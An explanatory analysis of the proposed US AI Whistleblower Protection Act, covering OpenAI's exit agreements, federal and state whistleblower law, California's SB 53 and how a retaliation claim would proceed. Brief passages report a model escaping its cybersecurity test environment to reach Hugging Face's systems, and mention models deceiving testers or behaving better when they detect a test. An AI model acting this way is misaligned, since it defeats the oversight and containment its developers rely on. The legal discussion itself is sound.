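# The AI Whistleblower Protection Act: the US Senate bill to protect AI workers who report dangers

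## Why the bill was written and what existing law leaves uncovered

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) is a bill before the US Congress that would forbid employers to punish workers for reporting security lapses, breaches of federal law or serious unaddressed dangers involving artificial intelligence (AI). Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 as S. 1792, with three Democrats and two Republicans as cosponsors. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the House companion, H.R. 3460. Both bills are pending, according to the National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for them.

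Most Americans who work for private companies are employed at will, which means their employer may fire them at any time, for any reason or none, unless a statute, a contract or a court-made rule forbids that reason. Whistleblower laws create exceptions by forbidding retaliation for certain reports, called protected disclosures. Retaliation includes firing, demoting, threatening, blacklisting or otherwise punishing a worker for making such a report. Each law defines the disclosures it protects by what they contain and who receives them. A worker whose report falls outside that definition can be fired for it unless another exception applies.

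Contracts can silence former employees. A non-disclosure agreement forbids a worker to reveal company information, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even when it is based on public facts. At AI companies, much of the power of these contracts comes from equity, a stake in the company. Equity makes up a substantial share of pay at many leading laboratories (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Vested equity is the part that an employee has already earned.

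### OpenAI's exit agreements

In mid-May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jan Leike, who led a team there with him, left the company and said little about why. The news site Vox soon reported a possible reason they said so little. According to IT Brew's *Sam Altman 'genuinely embarrassed' by OpenAI's ultra-restrictive NDAs* (2024), which summarised the Vox report, OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep the agreement secret. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. Restrictive contracts were common in the industry, but threatening to take away pay already earned was unusual. In a 2018 survey of tens of thousands of workers by the workplace network TeamBlind, over 15% said that a non-disclosure agreement had silenced them.

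Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, refused to sign when he resigned in 2024, which put his equity at risk. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* valued that equity at about $2 million, Sayidali and colleagues at nearly $2 million, and Gantt, in *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, at about $1.7 million. Some difference between the estimates is unsurprising because OpenAI was privately held and its shares had no public market price.

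The company backed down within days. On 18 May its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity, that the threat should never have appeared in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then obtained leaked papers that cast doubt on his claim not to have known. Gizmodo reported that they showed Altman and other senior executives had signed documents containing the equity provisions. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also released most of them from the non-disparagement terms, except, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), where both sides had promised not to disparage each other.

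Publicity achieved this without any change in the law. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that any other AI company remained free to propose similar contracts. Their use was somewhat limited, though. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, had severely restricted non-disparagement terms in severance agreements for workers other than supervisors, and a court might well refuse to enforce such a contract against a genuine whistleblower. But a researcher deciding whether to speak must consider the cost of a lawsuit as well as the chance of winning it.

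### From the open letter to the bill

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including four who were still at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

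The signatories argued that, without effective government oversight, insiders were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections did not help "because they focus on illegal activity", and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. This is the central argument for the bill, which Grassley introduced almost a year later.

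They asked the companies, rather than Congress, to end agreements that barred criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns with boards, regulators and an independent organisation, and to build a culture that tolerated open criticism as long as trade secrets were protected. They also asked for a promise not to retaliate against staff who made confidential information public after other routes had failed. The bill would protect only reports to the government and within the company, not disclosures to the press.

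In a letter of 1 July 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers urged the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, to investigate OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements. According to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs*, they alleged that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and had to forgo any government award for whistleblowing. The whistleblowers also gave the letter to Grassley's office, which shared it with reporters. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* quotes Grassley's response that the agreements "must change".

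In a letter to Altman on 1 August, Grassley (2024) cited the SEC complaint, the open letter and a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had compressed the safety testing of its GPT-4o model to meet a May launch date. The letter asked whether the company had removed the restrictive provisions from its agreements, how many requests to disclose information to federal authorities it had received from employees since 2023, whether it had permitted each disclosure, and how many SEC investigations it had faced. The question about permission addressed the complaint's central concern, because an employee who needs the employer's permission to report it has very little protection.

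Grassley's staff had requested records twice in July, and OpenAI had not supplied them by the time of the letter, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). An OpenAI spokesperson answered that its policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency, and that the company had voided the non-disparagement provisions in May. The company also denied cutting corners on safety.

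The bill followed nine months later. Senator Chuck Grassley's office says the alleged use of restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements prompted the bill, because such agreements discourage workers from approaching the federal government. In an interview his office published, Grassley said that AI whistleblowers had come to him directly and that the legislation was not about ending companies' right to confidentiality.

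A dispute at OpenAI in January 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell retaliation from an ordinary dismissal. The company fired Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president whose team wrote the rules for how people may use its products. According to the *Wall Street Journal*'s account, relayed in Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*, she had told colleagues that she opposed a planned mode for sexually explicit conversations and thought OpenAI's guardrails against child-exploitation content were too weak. OpenAI says she discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex, an allegation she calls "absolutely false". Its statement, which Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* also reports, credited her with valuable contributions and said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

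Sayidali and colleagues treat the dismissal as part of a pattern but grant that almost no one can prove it was retaliation. The published facts are poor evidence of how often AI companies punish dissent. They do show how much can depend on the burden of proof, for which the bill borrows the rules for aviation whistleblowers.

### What federal law covers

No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general, and none is specific to AI workers. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal research institute LawAI, explains that Congress has legislated for one industry or one kind of wrongdoing at a time. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* cites laws for nuclear energy in 1978, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010. Some industry-specific laws protect more than reports of lawbreaking. Railroad workers, for example,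 are also protected when they report hazardous safety or security conditions.

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers only federal employees. It protects them when they report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, without requiring them to identify a broken law, and the AI bill bases its wording on this standard. The 1989 act therefore protects a federal employee who tests AI models for an agency but not someone who runs the same tests at OpenAI.

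Securities law covers more of the private sector. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after Enron collapsed, can protect employees of publicly traded companies. Their report must concern securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a violation of SEC rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report violations of securities law to the SEC and offers them money. By Bullock and Arnold's count, the SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to some 444 whistleblowers since 2012.

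These laws would already protect some AI workers. For example, if a publicly traded company falsely tells investors that its new model passed a safety test, an employee who reports this to the SEC can claim protection because the company misled investors. Luskin notes that Dodd-Frank can apply when a company that is publicly traded or registered with the SEC breaks securities law in deploying its technology, marketing it or soliciting investment in it. The OpenAI whistleblowers of 2024 also relied on securities law, arguing that the company's agreements broke an SEC rule against impeding reports. But securities law exists to protect investors, so if a company is fully honest with its shareholders about a dangerous model, its staff may have nothing to report under either act.

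Workplace safety law covers far more employers but is narrower in subject. The Occupational Safety and Health Act forbids employers to retaliate against employees who file complaints with the federal workplace safety agency. The Act addresses hazards to people at work, which do not include an AI model that could help a stranger attack a power grid.

### California, New York and other states

Among the states, California matters most for AI workers because most of the leading developers have their headquarters there. Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report, to a government agency or inside the company, what they reasonably believe to be a violation of any federal, state or local law. It does not cover contractors or reports of dangers that break no law.

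California partly closed the second gap in September 2025 with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The act applies to "frontier developers", those who have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers.

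Much of SB 53's value to whistleblowers comes from the new legal duties it created, because section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a breach of them. The larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and make no materially false statements about such risk. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. For example, an engineer with no safety role who learns that a large developer is ignoring its published plan can now report this with legal protection.

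When a danger involves no violation of the law, SB 53 protects only "covered employees" who report it, meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks a court could read this phrase to include a large share of a laboratory's staff or only part of its safety team. Any ordinary reading excludes contractors, although companies often hire them for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.

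A covered employee must also clear a high threshold. The danger has to come from a "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must arise in one of a few ways:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
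- the model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

In Gantt's example, an employee who had disclosed early on that some models foster emotional attachment and contribute to psychotic episodes would probably not have met the threshold, even if the warning was well founded.

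San Francisco Public Press reported that amendments in early September 2025 narrowed SB 53, under which contractors and board members could also have qualified for protection in earlier drafts. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the legislation, defended the change, arguing that protecting too many people would invite unfair use and expose trade secrets. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, objected that a whistleblower would now need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would cause.

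Rosenberg has the stronger argument about the threshold because the risks of a new model are hard to quantify, though SB 53 requires only reasonable cause to believe, not proof. The Public Press goes too far in listing SB 53 as offering no protection before harm occurs. Covered employees may report a catastrophic risk in advance, and any employee may report a violation of the act before anyone is hurt.

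New York's general law is broader than California's on this point. Section 740 of its Labor Law, as posted by Columbia University for its staff, protects employees who tell a supervisor or a public body about a practice they reasonably believe is illegal or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The definition of employee includes former employees and independent contractors, according to Justia's *Retaliatory Action by Employers; Prohibition* (2022).

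Sources disagree on whether the state's new AI statute, the RAISE Act, will protect whistleblowers, so section 740 is the more certain protection for now. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators removed the act's whistleblower provisions before passage, and the Public Press also expects New York to rely on section 740. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026), a weaker source, lists employee protections in its summary of the amendments that became law in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers will then have to notify employees of their rights and obligations under it, according to Reed Smith's *What's new in New York employment law*.

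Illinois, like New York, is an exception among the states, although Sayidali and colleagues call New York the exception. According to LawAI, Illinois protects any employee who believes in good faith that an employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. In many states, a dismissed worker can also sue under the common law, which is judge-made law, by arguing that the firing violated a clear public policy. Such claims sometimes succeed, but even a lawyer may struggle to predict which ones will.

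### A warning about a danger that breaks no law

Bullock and Arnold use a hypothetical case to show what existing law leaves uncovered. A company trains a model that outperforms its rivals, but an internal evaluation finds that users can, with a little effort, get past its safeguards and have it plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to compete, the company adds protections that its staff consider easy to evade, and releases the model. A researcher on the evaluation team in San Francisco reports the results in confidence to a federal agency, and the company fires the researcher for it.

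The Whistleblower Protection Act does not cover the researcher, who does not work for the government. Securities law does not help either if the company has not misled investors. Section 1102.5 requires a reasonable belief that someone broke a law, and it is doubtful that anyone did. SB 53 very likely covers a member of the evaluation team, but LawAI reads the act as excluding cyberattacks that a human directs the model to commit, whatever their scale. That leaves a common-law claim with an uncertain outcome.

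In Bullock and Arnold's version, the company also misrepresents its test results in public. This might now matter for a large developer, because SB 53, which became law after they wrote, forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the company could reply that an attack directed by humans falls outside the act's definition of catastrophic risk. If the same researcher worked in New York or Illinois, the state's general law would probably apply, so protection for the same warning depends on where the researcher works.

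The company could also sue the researcher after dismissing them, because the test results could well be a trade secret. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only when their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A researcher who reports a danger that breaks no law falls outside that immunity too.

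Sayidali and colleagues describe a recent incident in which an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation exploited an unknown vulnerability, broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 lists a model's escape from its developer's control among the ways catastrophic harm could occur. But it would have protected an employee who foresaw this escape and warned a federal agency only if the employee had reasonable cause to expect more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from that single incident.

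## Who and which reports the bill would protect

An employee who foresaw that escape and warned a federal agency would not need to have expected 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage to qualify for the bill's protection. Sections 2 and 3(a), in the text that the U.S. Congress published, set five conditions that every report must meet, however important the warning: the person must be a covered individual, the report must concern a subject the bill covers, the person's belief must be reasonable, the recipient must be on the bill's list, and the act of reporting must be lawful.

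### Workers, employers and outside evaluators

A covered individual is anyone who is or was an employee or independent contractor. The person's job does not matter, so a recruiter who sees an alarming test result qualifies, just as the engineer who ran the test does.

The bill defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays a covered individual for work. An employer can be any size and needs no connection with the AI industry, so the definition includes a hospital that uses AI to read scans and a start-up with a single contractor. The payment requirement does exclude some relationships. A company that rejects a job applicant for having once reported a rival has never paid that applicant, so it is probably not an employer for this purpose. The Whistleblower Protection Act, by contrast, covers people who apply for federal jobs, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower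 Protection Act (WPA)* (2024) explains.

Payment matters most for outside evaluators. AI developers sometimes let researchers from independent organisations test a model before its release. These researchers may notice that a developer has published only the favourable test results or misled a regulator. But they work for their own organisation, often under an unpaid partnership with the developer, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026), an analysis by Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues for the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA). Both organisations want Congress to pass a stronger version of the bill.

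The gap is narrower than their account suggests, because the bill does not require the reported wrongdoing to be the employer's own. If an evaluator reports a developer to a federal agency, and the evaluation organisation fires her to keep the developer's goodwill, she has a claim against the organisation. She has no claim against the developer if it shuts her out of its systems or presses her organisation to drop her. The bill also does not protect a warning she gives to the developer's safety staff, because internal recipients must work for her employer. Neither limit applies to a freelance tester whom the developer pays directly.

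Gitau and colleagues compare evaluators to the workers in *Lawson v. FMR*, a Supreme Court case about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Court voted 6–3 to extend the Act's protection to employees of a public company's private contractors and subcontractors, according to SCOTUSblog's *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014). Almost all mutual funds have no employees and rely on independent advisers to manage them. The Court reasoned that protecting only a public company's own employees would therefore have left out the whole industry, according to Justia's *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014).

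*Lawson* is a good argument for protecting people who watch a company from outside, but it is not a precedent for letting them sue the contractor's client, a right evaluators lack. Hamilton and Waltemath (2014), in *SOX whistleblower provision extends to public company's private contractors*, quote Justice Ginsburg's conclusion that a contractor may not retaliate against "its own employee". The AI bill already forbids such retaliation. The Court also mentioned possible limits on its ruling, including that a firm might count as a contractor only if its work lasts "a significant period of time", as Morgan Lewis' *SOX Protections for Employees of Public Companies' Contractors and Subcontractors* (2014) reports. A short pre-release test might not meet that condition.

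Gitau and colleagues propose an amendment that would protect anyone to whom an employer gives access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. It would also widen "employer" to include any entity, such as the developer, whose written contract lets it influence that person's work. Grassley has dealt with a similar problem before. He and Senator Patrick Leahy wrote the Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower provision, and later protested that the Labor Department's narrow readings of it had led to the dismissal of over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. Many of those workers lost because their employer was a private subsidiary, and Congress added subsidiaries to the law in 2010.

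### Security lapses and breaches of federal law

An AI security vulnerability is a security lapse that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire "emerging artificial intelligence technology", by theft or other means. A typical case would be a company leaving a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, on a server that outsiders can reach. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The lapse counts even if nobody has taken the weights yet and the company has broken no law.

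The term "AI security vulnerability" does not cover misbehaviour by a model, such as deceiving its testers or helping a user plan an attack. Even the breakout that reached Hugging Face would count only if the same lapse could have let a person acquire the model. The technology must also be comparable to the state of the art at the time of the lapse. A developer's newest flagship model would meet this requirement, but one from several years earlier probably would not, even if a thief could still do harm with it.

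Reports about other matters must concern an AI violation, which the bill defines in two ways. One is any violation of federal law "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI. The violation need not involve safety. A bank employee who reports that a lending model breaks federal discrimination law would qualify. Read literally, the definition would also cover an accountant who reports tax fraud that a developer committed while training a model, though a court might not accept that reading. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal employees' reports of trivial violations do not qualify for protection. The AI bill has no such exception, but courts might create one.

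The definition of AI is broad too. It has five alternatives, and a technology needs to meet only one. The definition could cover a spam filter that learns from data, a warehouse robot, or a program that screens job applications.

The bill excludes any "common commercial product" with AI embedded in it, such as a word processor or a map navigation system, but this removes very little from its coverage. The exclusion is part of the definition of "artificial system", while the definition of AI violation uses the broader term "artificial intelligence". Four of the five alternatives for artificial intelligence refer to an artificial system, but the other refers to "a set of techniques, including machine learning", that approximates a cognitive task. A word processor's text prediction could therefore count as artificial intelligence because it is a technique, even if the word processor is an excluded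 product. The exclusion has more effect on AI security vulnerabilities, which must involve an artificial system, but few word processors are state-of-the-art AI anyway.

Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025), a law firm's briefing for employers, says the bill applies to "just about any AI system". The firm suggests that industry groups may want to comment on this scope, since the bill could cover every employer that uses AI tools. It also expects complaints about allegedly biased algorithms, weak safeguards and "other subjective concerns". The firm is right about the breadth, but "subjective" is less fair, because the bill requires a worker's belief to be reasonable and a danger to be substantial and specific.

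Bullock and Arnold stress that the bill imposes no affirmative obligations, so a company complies by not retaliating. A careful employer would do more in practice. Fisher Phillips advises companies to train managers and preserve internal messages about AI concerns, so that they can later justify a dismissal. The bill's breadth would therefore impose a modest cost on a large AI developer and a more noticeable one on a small firm that merely uses a chatbot.

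The bill's supporters also consider it too narrow because it covers violations of federal law but not state law, and much of the new law on AI comes from states such as California, New York and Colorado. Gitau and colleagues would add violations of state laws that relate to AI. They point out that federal employees are already protected when they report a violation of "any law, rule, or regulation". The omission would matter little to most employees in California, because section 1102.5 already protects reports of state violations and the bill has no clause that displaces state whistleblower laws. It would matter more to contractors, whom section 1102.5 does not cover.

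Luskin also proposes protecting reports that a company has broken its own safety and security protocols, and gives OpenAI's hurried testing of GPT-4o as an example. Under the bill's present wording, an employee who reported such a lapse would be protected only if they could connect it to a federal violation, a security vulnerability or an unaddressed danger.

### "Substantial and specific danger"

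The other kind of AI violation is a failure to respond appropriately when AI may pose a "substantial and specific danger" to national security or to the public's health or safety. The National Whistleblower Center considers this clause especially important because it covers dangers even when no one has broken a law.

Courts have long applied the same phrase to federal employees. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told the *Washington Post* that the force had too few officers, and the Interior Department later dismissed her. Her case reached the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which considered three factors in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (Dyk, 2010): how likely the harm is, when it may occur, and how serious it would be. Likelihood and timing determine whether a danger is specific, and seriousness determines whether it is substantial.

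Chambers had said that traffic accidents were increasing on a parkway where two officers often patrolled instead of the recommended four. The court protected this remark because it identified a serious harm, its cause and a place where the harm was already happening. It did not protect her disclosure that she had asked for $8 million more in funding, which described no danger by itself. The court returned the case, without reinstating Chambers, to the board that hears federal employment disputes to decide whether other charges justified her dismissal.

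The harm need not have happened yet. One of the earlier decisions that Dyk lists protected a designer of body armour who warned that real mines were far more powerful than the threat he had been told to design for. An AI evaluator may be in a similar position if they know that a model's safeguards are too weak for the attacks it will face once released. But a danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" does not qualify.

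Sayidali and colleagues are therefore right that the standard does not require a catastrophe. AI workers will often find it harder to meet the requirement that the danger be specific. Suppose a test shows that a model can write working attack code for the software that runs a power grid, and the company plans to release the model next month. The tester can identify the harm, its cause and roughly when it could begin. A colleague who fears that some future model will escape human control cannot identify any of these precisely, although the harm might be far greater. Bullock and Arnold also expect that the bill would not protect reports of highly speculative harms. Some test results fall between these cases because they show a worrying tendency but no particular harm, such as a finding that a model behaves better when it detects a test. It is hard to predict how a court would treat reports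 of them.

The old cases also give little guidance on national security, which the AI bill adds to the standard for federal employees. They would not bind the Labor Department or the district courts that would hear claims under the bill, though a judge would probably consult them.

### Reasonable belief and the employer's response

The bill protects a report even if it turns out to be wrong, as long as the person "reasonably believes" that the conduct reported is an AI security vulnerability or an AI violation. In federal employees' whistleblower cases, a belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer, knowing what the employee knew or could readily find out, could reasonably reach the same conclusion. If courts apply this test to the AI bill, sincerity alone will not be enough, so Luskin's description of the requirement as good faith slightly understates it. Expertise will help show that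 a belief is reasonable, just as Chambers's knowledge of public safety counted in her favour.

Gitau and colleagues object to the danger clause's phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which they say is unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. They argue that a worker would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. They add that nobody would know what counts as appropriate until courts had spent years deciding cases, and that an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. They would delete the phrase and protect reports of the danger itself.

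The second burden is lighter than they suggest. If a company reacts to a bad test result by adding a filter that an engineer can get around in minutes, it will argue that it responded. But the engineer only has to show that someone with her knowledge could reasonably think the filter was inadequate, not that it actually was, and getting around it in minutes is good evidence for that.

The reasonable-belief standard helps less with timing. If an engineer discovers a danger in the morning and tells her manager that afternoon, the company has not yet failed to respond, because it did not know about the danger. Read literally, the danger clause does not cover this first warning, even though it is the warning a well-run company should most want to hear. A sympathetic court might treat it as information "regarding" an AI violation, but the engineer could not count on that when deciding whether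 to speak.

On balance, the case for deleting the phrase is strong, mainly because of the first warning. The phrase may still serve some purpose, because every advanced model has known dangers, and without the phrase an employee could disclose confidential details of a danger that the company was handling well. But the bill limits the damage by protecting disclosures only to officials and people within the company. Federal employees have also had a similar protection for decades without such a phrase.

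### Managers, officials and the press

Inside the company, a worker may report to a supervisor or to anyone else who the worker reasonably believes has authority to investigate or address the misconduct. That would normally include a compliance officer but not an ordinary coworker. A worker may also report to the appropriate regulatory official, the Attorney General, "a regulatory or law enforcement agency", or any member or committee of Congress, without telling the company first.

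The bill's text does not limit these agencies to federal ones, though Luskin's summary refers to federal agencies. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to name state regulators and state attorneys general. A state attorney general's office is a law enforcement agency in the ordinary sense, so the current wording may already include it, but naming it would remove the doubt.

Journalists and the public are not on the list. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure in three situations:

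- the worker has already reported the matter and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable time;
- the worker reasonably believes that the danger is imminent and serious;
- the worker reasonably believes that reporting through other channels would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

This protection would still not cover classified information. They describe letting employees go directly to the public as unprecedented in the United States, but federal employees already have this protection. The Whistleblower Protection Act protects their disclosures to any audience, including the news media, unless a statute specifically prohibits the disclosure or an executive order requires secrecy for defence or foreign affairs. Chambers's remark about the parkway, for example, was a disclosure to a newspaper. The AI bill uses that act's danger standard but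 protects disclosures to fewer audiences.

One reason to treat companies differently is the risk to their technical secrets. Bullock and Arnold warn that an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees hand these secrets to competitors, and competitors can also read anything published in a newspaper. The proposed conditions address much of this concern, but the exception for expected retaliation is very wide because most people who need a whistleblower law have some reason to expect retaliation. Many could therefore skip the official channels. An exception for imminent danger would be easier to defend.

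### Lawful acts, refusals and help for colleagues

The bill protects only a "lawful act", so an engineer who breaks into a colleague's account to collect evidence could lose protection even if the evidence proves her right. Disclosing trade secrets could also be a problem, because the existing federal immunity for disclosing them to officials covers only suspected violations of law. If an engineer disclosed secret test results about a danger that broke no law, the company could argue that the disclosure was unlawful and that the bill therefore does not protect her. A court might reject this argument because it would defeat much of the purpose of the danger clause, but an express immunity would settle the question. A non-disclosure agreement would not give the company the same argument, because the bill's rights override contracts.

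The bill also protects only the acts it lists: giving information to a permitted recipient, or starting, testifying in or assisting an official investigation or proceeding. Refusing an order is not listed, so an engineer who refuses to falsify a safety report for a federal agency, but does not report the order, has no protection for the refusal. The bill also does not expressly protect a worker who helps a colleague prepare a complaint. Federal employees have both protections, and Gitau and colleagues propose adding them to the bill. Their amendment on refusals would cover orders that the worker reasonably believes would require her to break federal law or a state law on AI, so an engineer who refused to help release a dangerous but lawful model would still have no protection for the refusal.

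### One engineer, four reports

Suppose an engineer employed by a large AI developer in San Francisco finds the weights of the company's newest model on an exposed server. She also runs a test in which the model produces a workable plan to attack a water system. She tells her manager about the test, but the company schedules the model's release without fixing the problem. The table applies the bill to four reports she might make.

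| Report | Does the bill cover the subject? | Is the recipient on the list? | Would the bill protect her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed weights, to her manager | Yes, as an AI security vulnerability | Yes, as her supervisor | Yes |
| The test result, to a member of Congress | Yes, if she reasonably believes the company's response was inadequate | Yes | Probably |
| The test result, to a journalist | Yes, on the same condition | No | No |
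| A breach of SB 53, to California's attorney general | Not as a breach of state law alone | Probably, as a law enforcement agency | Not on that basis |

Her report to Congress is fairly safe because the company decided to go ahead with the release. If she had gone to Congress on the day of the test, before telling anyone at work, the company could have argued that it had not yet failed to respond. Speaking to a journalist would not cancel her protection for the report to Congress, but the bill would not stop the company from firing her for speaking to the journalist.

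Whether the engineer's report to California's attorney general is protected depends on the breach. If the company failed to publish its safety plan on time, section 1102.5 would protect the engineer, but the bill would not. Neither would protect a contractor who made the same report. If the company instead ignored its plan by releasing the model despite the test result, that could also count as a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, and the bill would probably protect both the engineer and the contractor.

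## How a retaliation claim would work and what a winner would receive

Suppose the company fires the engineer on 1 March, three weeks after she told a member of Congress about the water-system test. Each year, she received $300,000 in salary and $400,000 in vested equity. Under section 3(b) of the bill, she would have to complain to the Labor Department before she could go to court. The department would use the AIR21 procedure, which Congress created in 2000 for aviation workers who report safety violations.

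Within the department, such complaints go to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA's *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints Under the Anti-Money Laundering Act* (2025) is the best guide to how it would handle an AI worker's complaint, because that act's enforcement clause matches the bill's almost word for word.

### From complaint to courtroom

Under the AIR21 procedure in the U.S. Code (2023), the engineer has 90 days to file her first complaint, so she must file by 30 May. The period starts when she learns of the decision, or should have learned of it, even if she keeps working for a while. If her manager had told her on 15 February that her job would end on 1 March, her deadline would be 16 May. The complaint needs no particular form, and she could make it orally.

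OSHA must dismiss the complaint unless she offers some initial evidence that her report contributed to the firing. The three-week gap would probably be enough. OSHA has 60 days from the filing date to decide whether there is reasonable cause to believe her. If it finds reasonable cause, it issues a preliminary order granting relief. Either side then has 30 days to object and request a hearing before an administrative law judge, who considers the case afresh. The loser can ask the department's Administrative Review Board to review the judge's decision, and can challenge the department's final order in a federal appeals court.

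If the department has issued no final decision after 180 days, and the engineer has not delayed the case in bad faith, she can take her claim to a federal district court. If she had filed on 30 May, she could do so after 26 November. Most contested cases would probably last that long, because the statutory limits for the investigation, the objections and the final order add up to 210 days, not counting the hearing. In court the case starts over, and either side can insist on a jury. The National Whistleblower Center considers this route critical because it spares workers the long delays of administrative cases.

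A worker could lose access to the court in two ways. If OSHA rejects her complaint and she fails to object within 30 days, the rejection becomes final. The Labor Department's position under the Anti-Money Laundering Act is also that a worker cannot sue once the department has issued a final decision, even if that decision took longer than 180 days. On that reading, she could not wait for the board's ruling and then take her case to a jury if she lost.

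### Three deadlines for suing

The bill sets separate time limits for suing in court. A worker may not sue more than 6 years after the retaliation "or" more than 3 years after she knew, or should have known, the material facts. Gitau and colleagues read these two limits as "whichever is later". In any case, she may not sue more than 10 years after the retaliation.

Those words are not in the bill. A rule that forbids an action after either of two dates would ordinarily forbid it once the earlier date has passed. The National Whistleblower Center's description of the period as at least three years, with possible extensions, fits this reading. An engineer who knew on 1 March why the company had fired her would have three years from that date.

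The 10-year limit is the best argument for the later date. If 6 years were always the maximum, the 10-year limit would never affect anyone, and courts try to avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless. On Gitau and colleagues' reading, the limit stops a worker who discovers the facts in the ninth year from suing in the twelfth. Because the bill's grammar still favours the earlier date, Congress should specify which one it means.

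Few workers would be affected, however, because everyone must complain to the Labor Department before going to court. The National Whistleblower Center praises the long period for giving whistleblowers time to find new work before they begin a public case. But a worker who waited four months before complaining to the department would probably lose her claim.

Sarbanes-Oxley now allows 180 days at this first stage, according to the current text in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*. The original 2002 act, which the Department of Labor reproduces, allowed 90 days, as the AI bill does. Extending the AI bill's deadline to 180 days would probably save more claims than any clarification of the court deadlines.

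### What each side must prove

At the Labor Department, the engineer must show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in her dismissal, even if it wasn't the main reason. If she succeeds, the company can still win by proving with "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired her anyway. OSHA explains that this means showing the claim is highly probable or reasonably certain. A few missed deadlines would seldom be enough, but the company would have a stronger case if it had dismissed colleagues with similar records who had reported nothing.

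This second step could decide a dispute like Ryan Beiermeister's. If a company said it had dismissed a worker for misconduct, but she showed that her protected warnings had contributed to the dismissal, the company would have to prove that it would have dismissed her for the misconduct alone.

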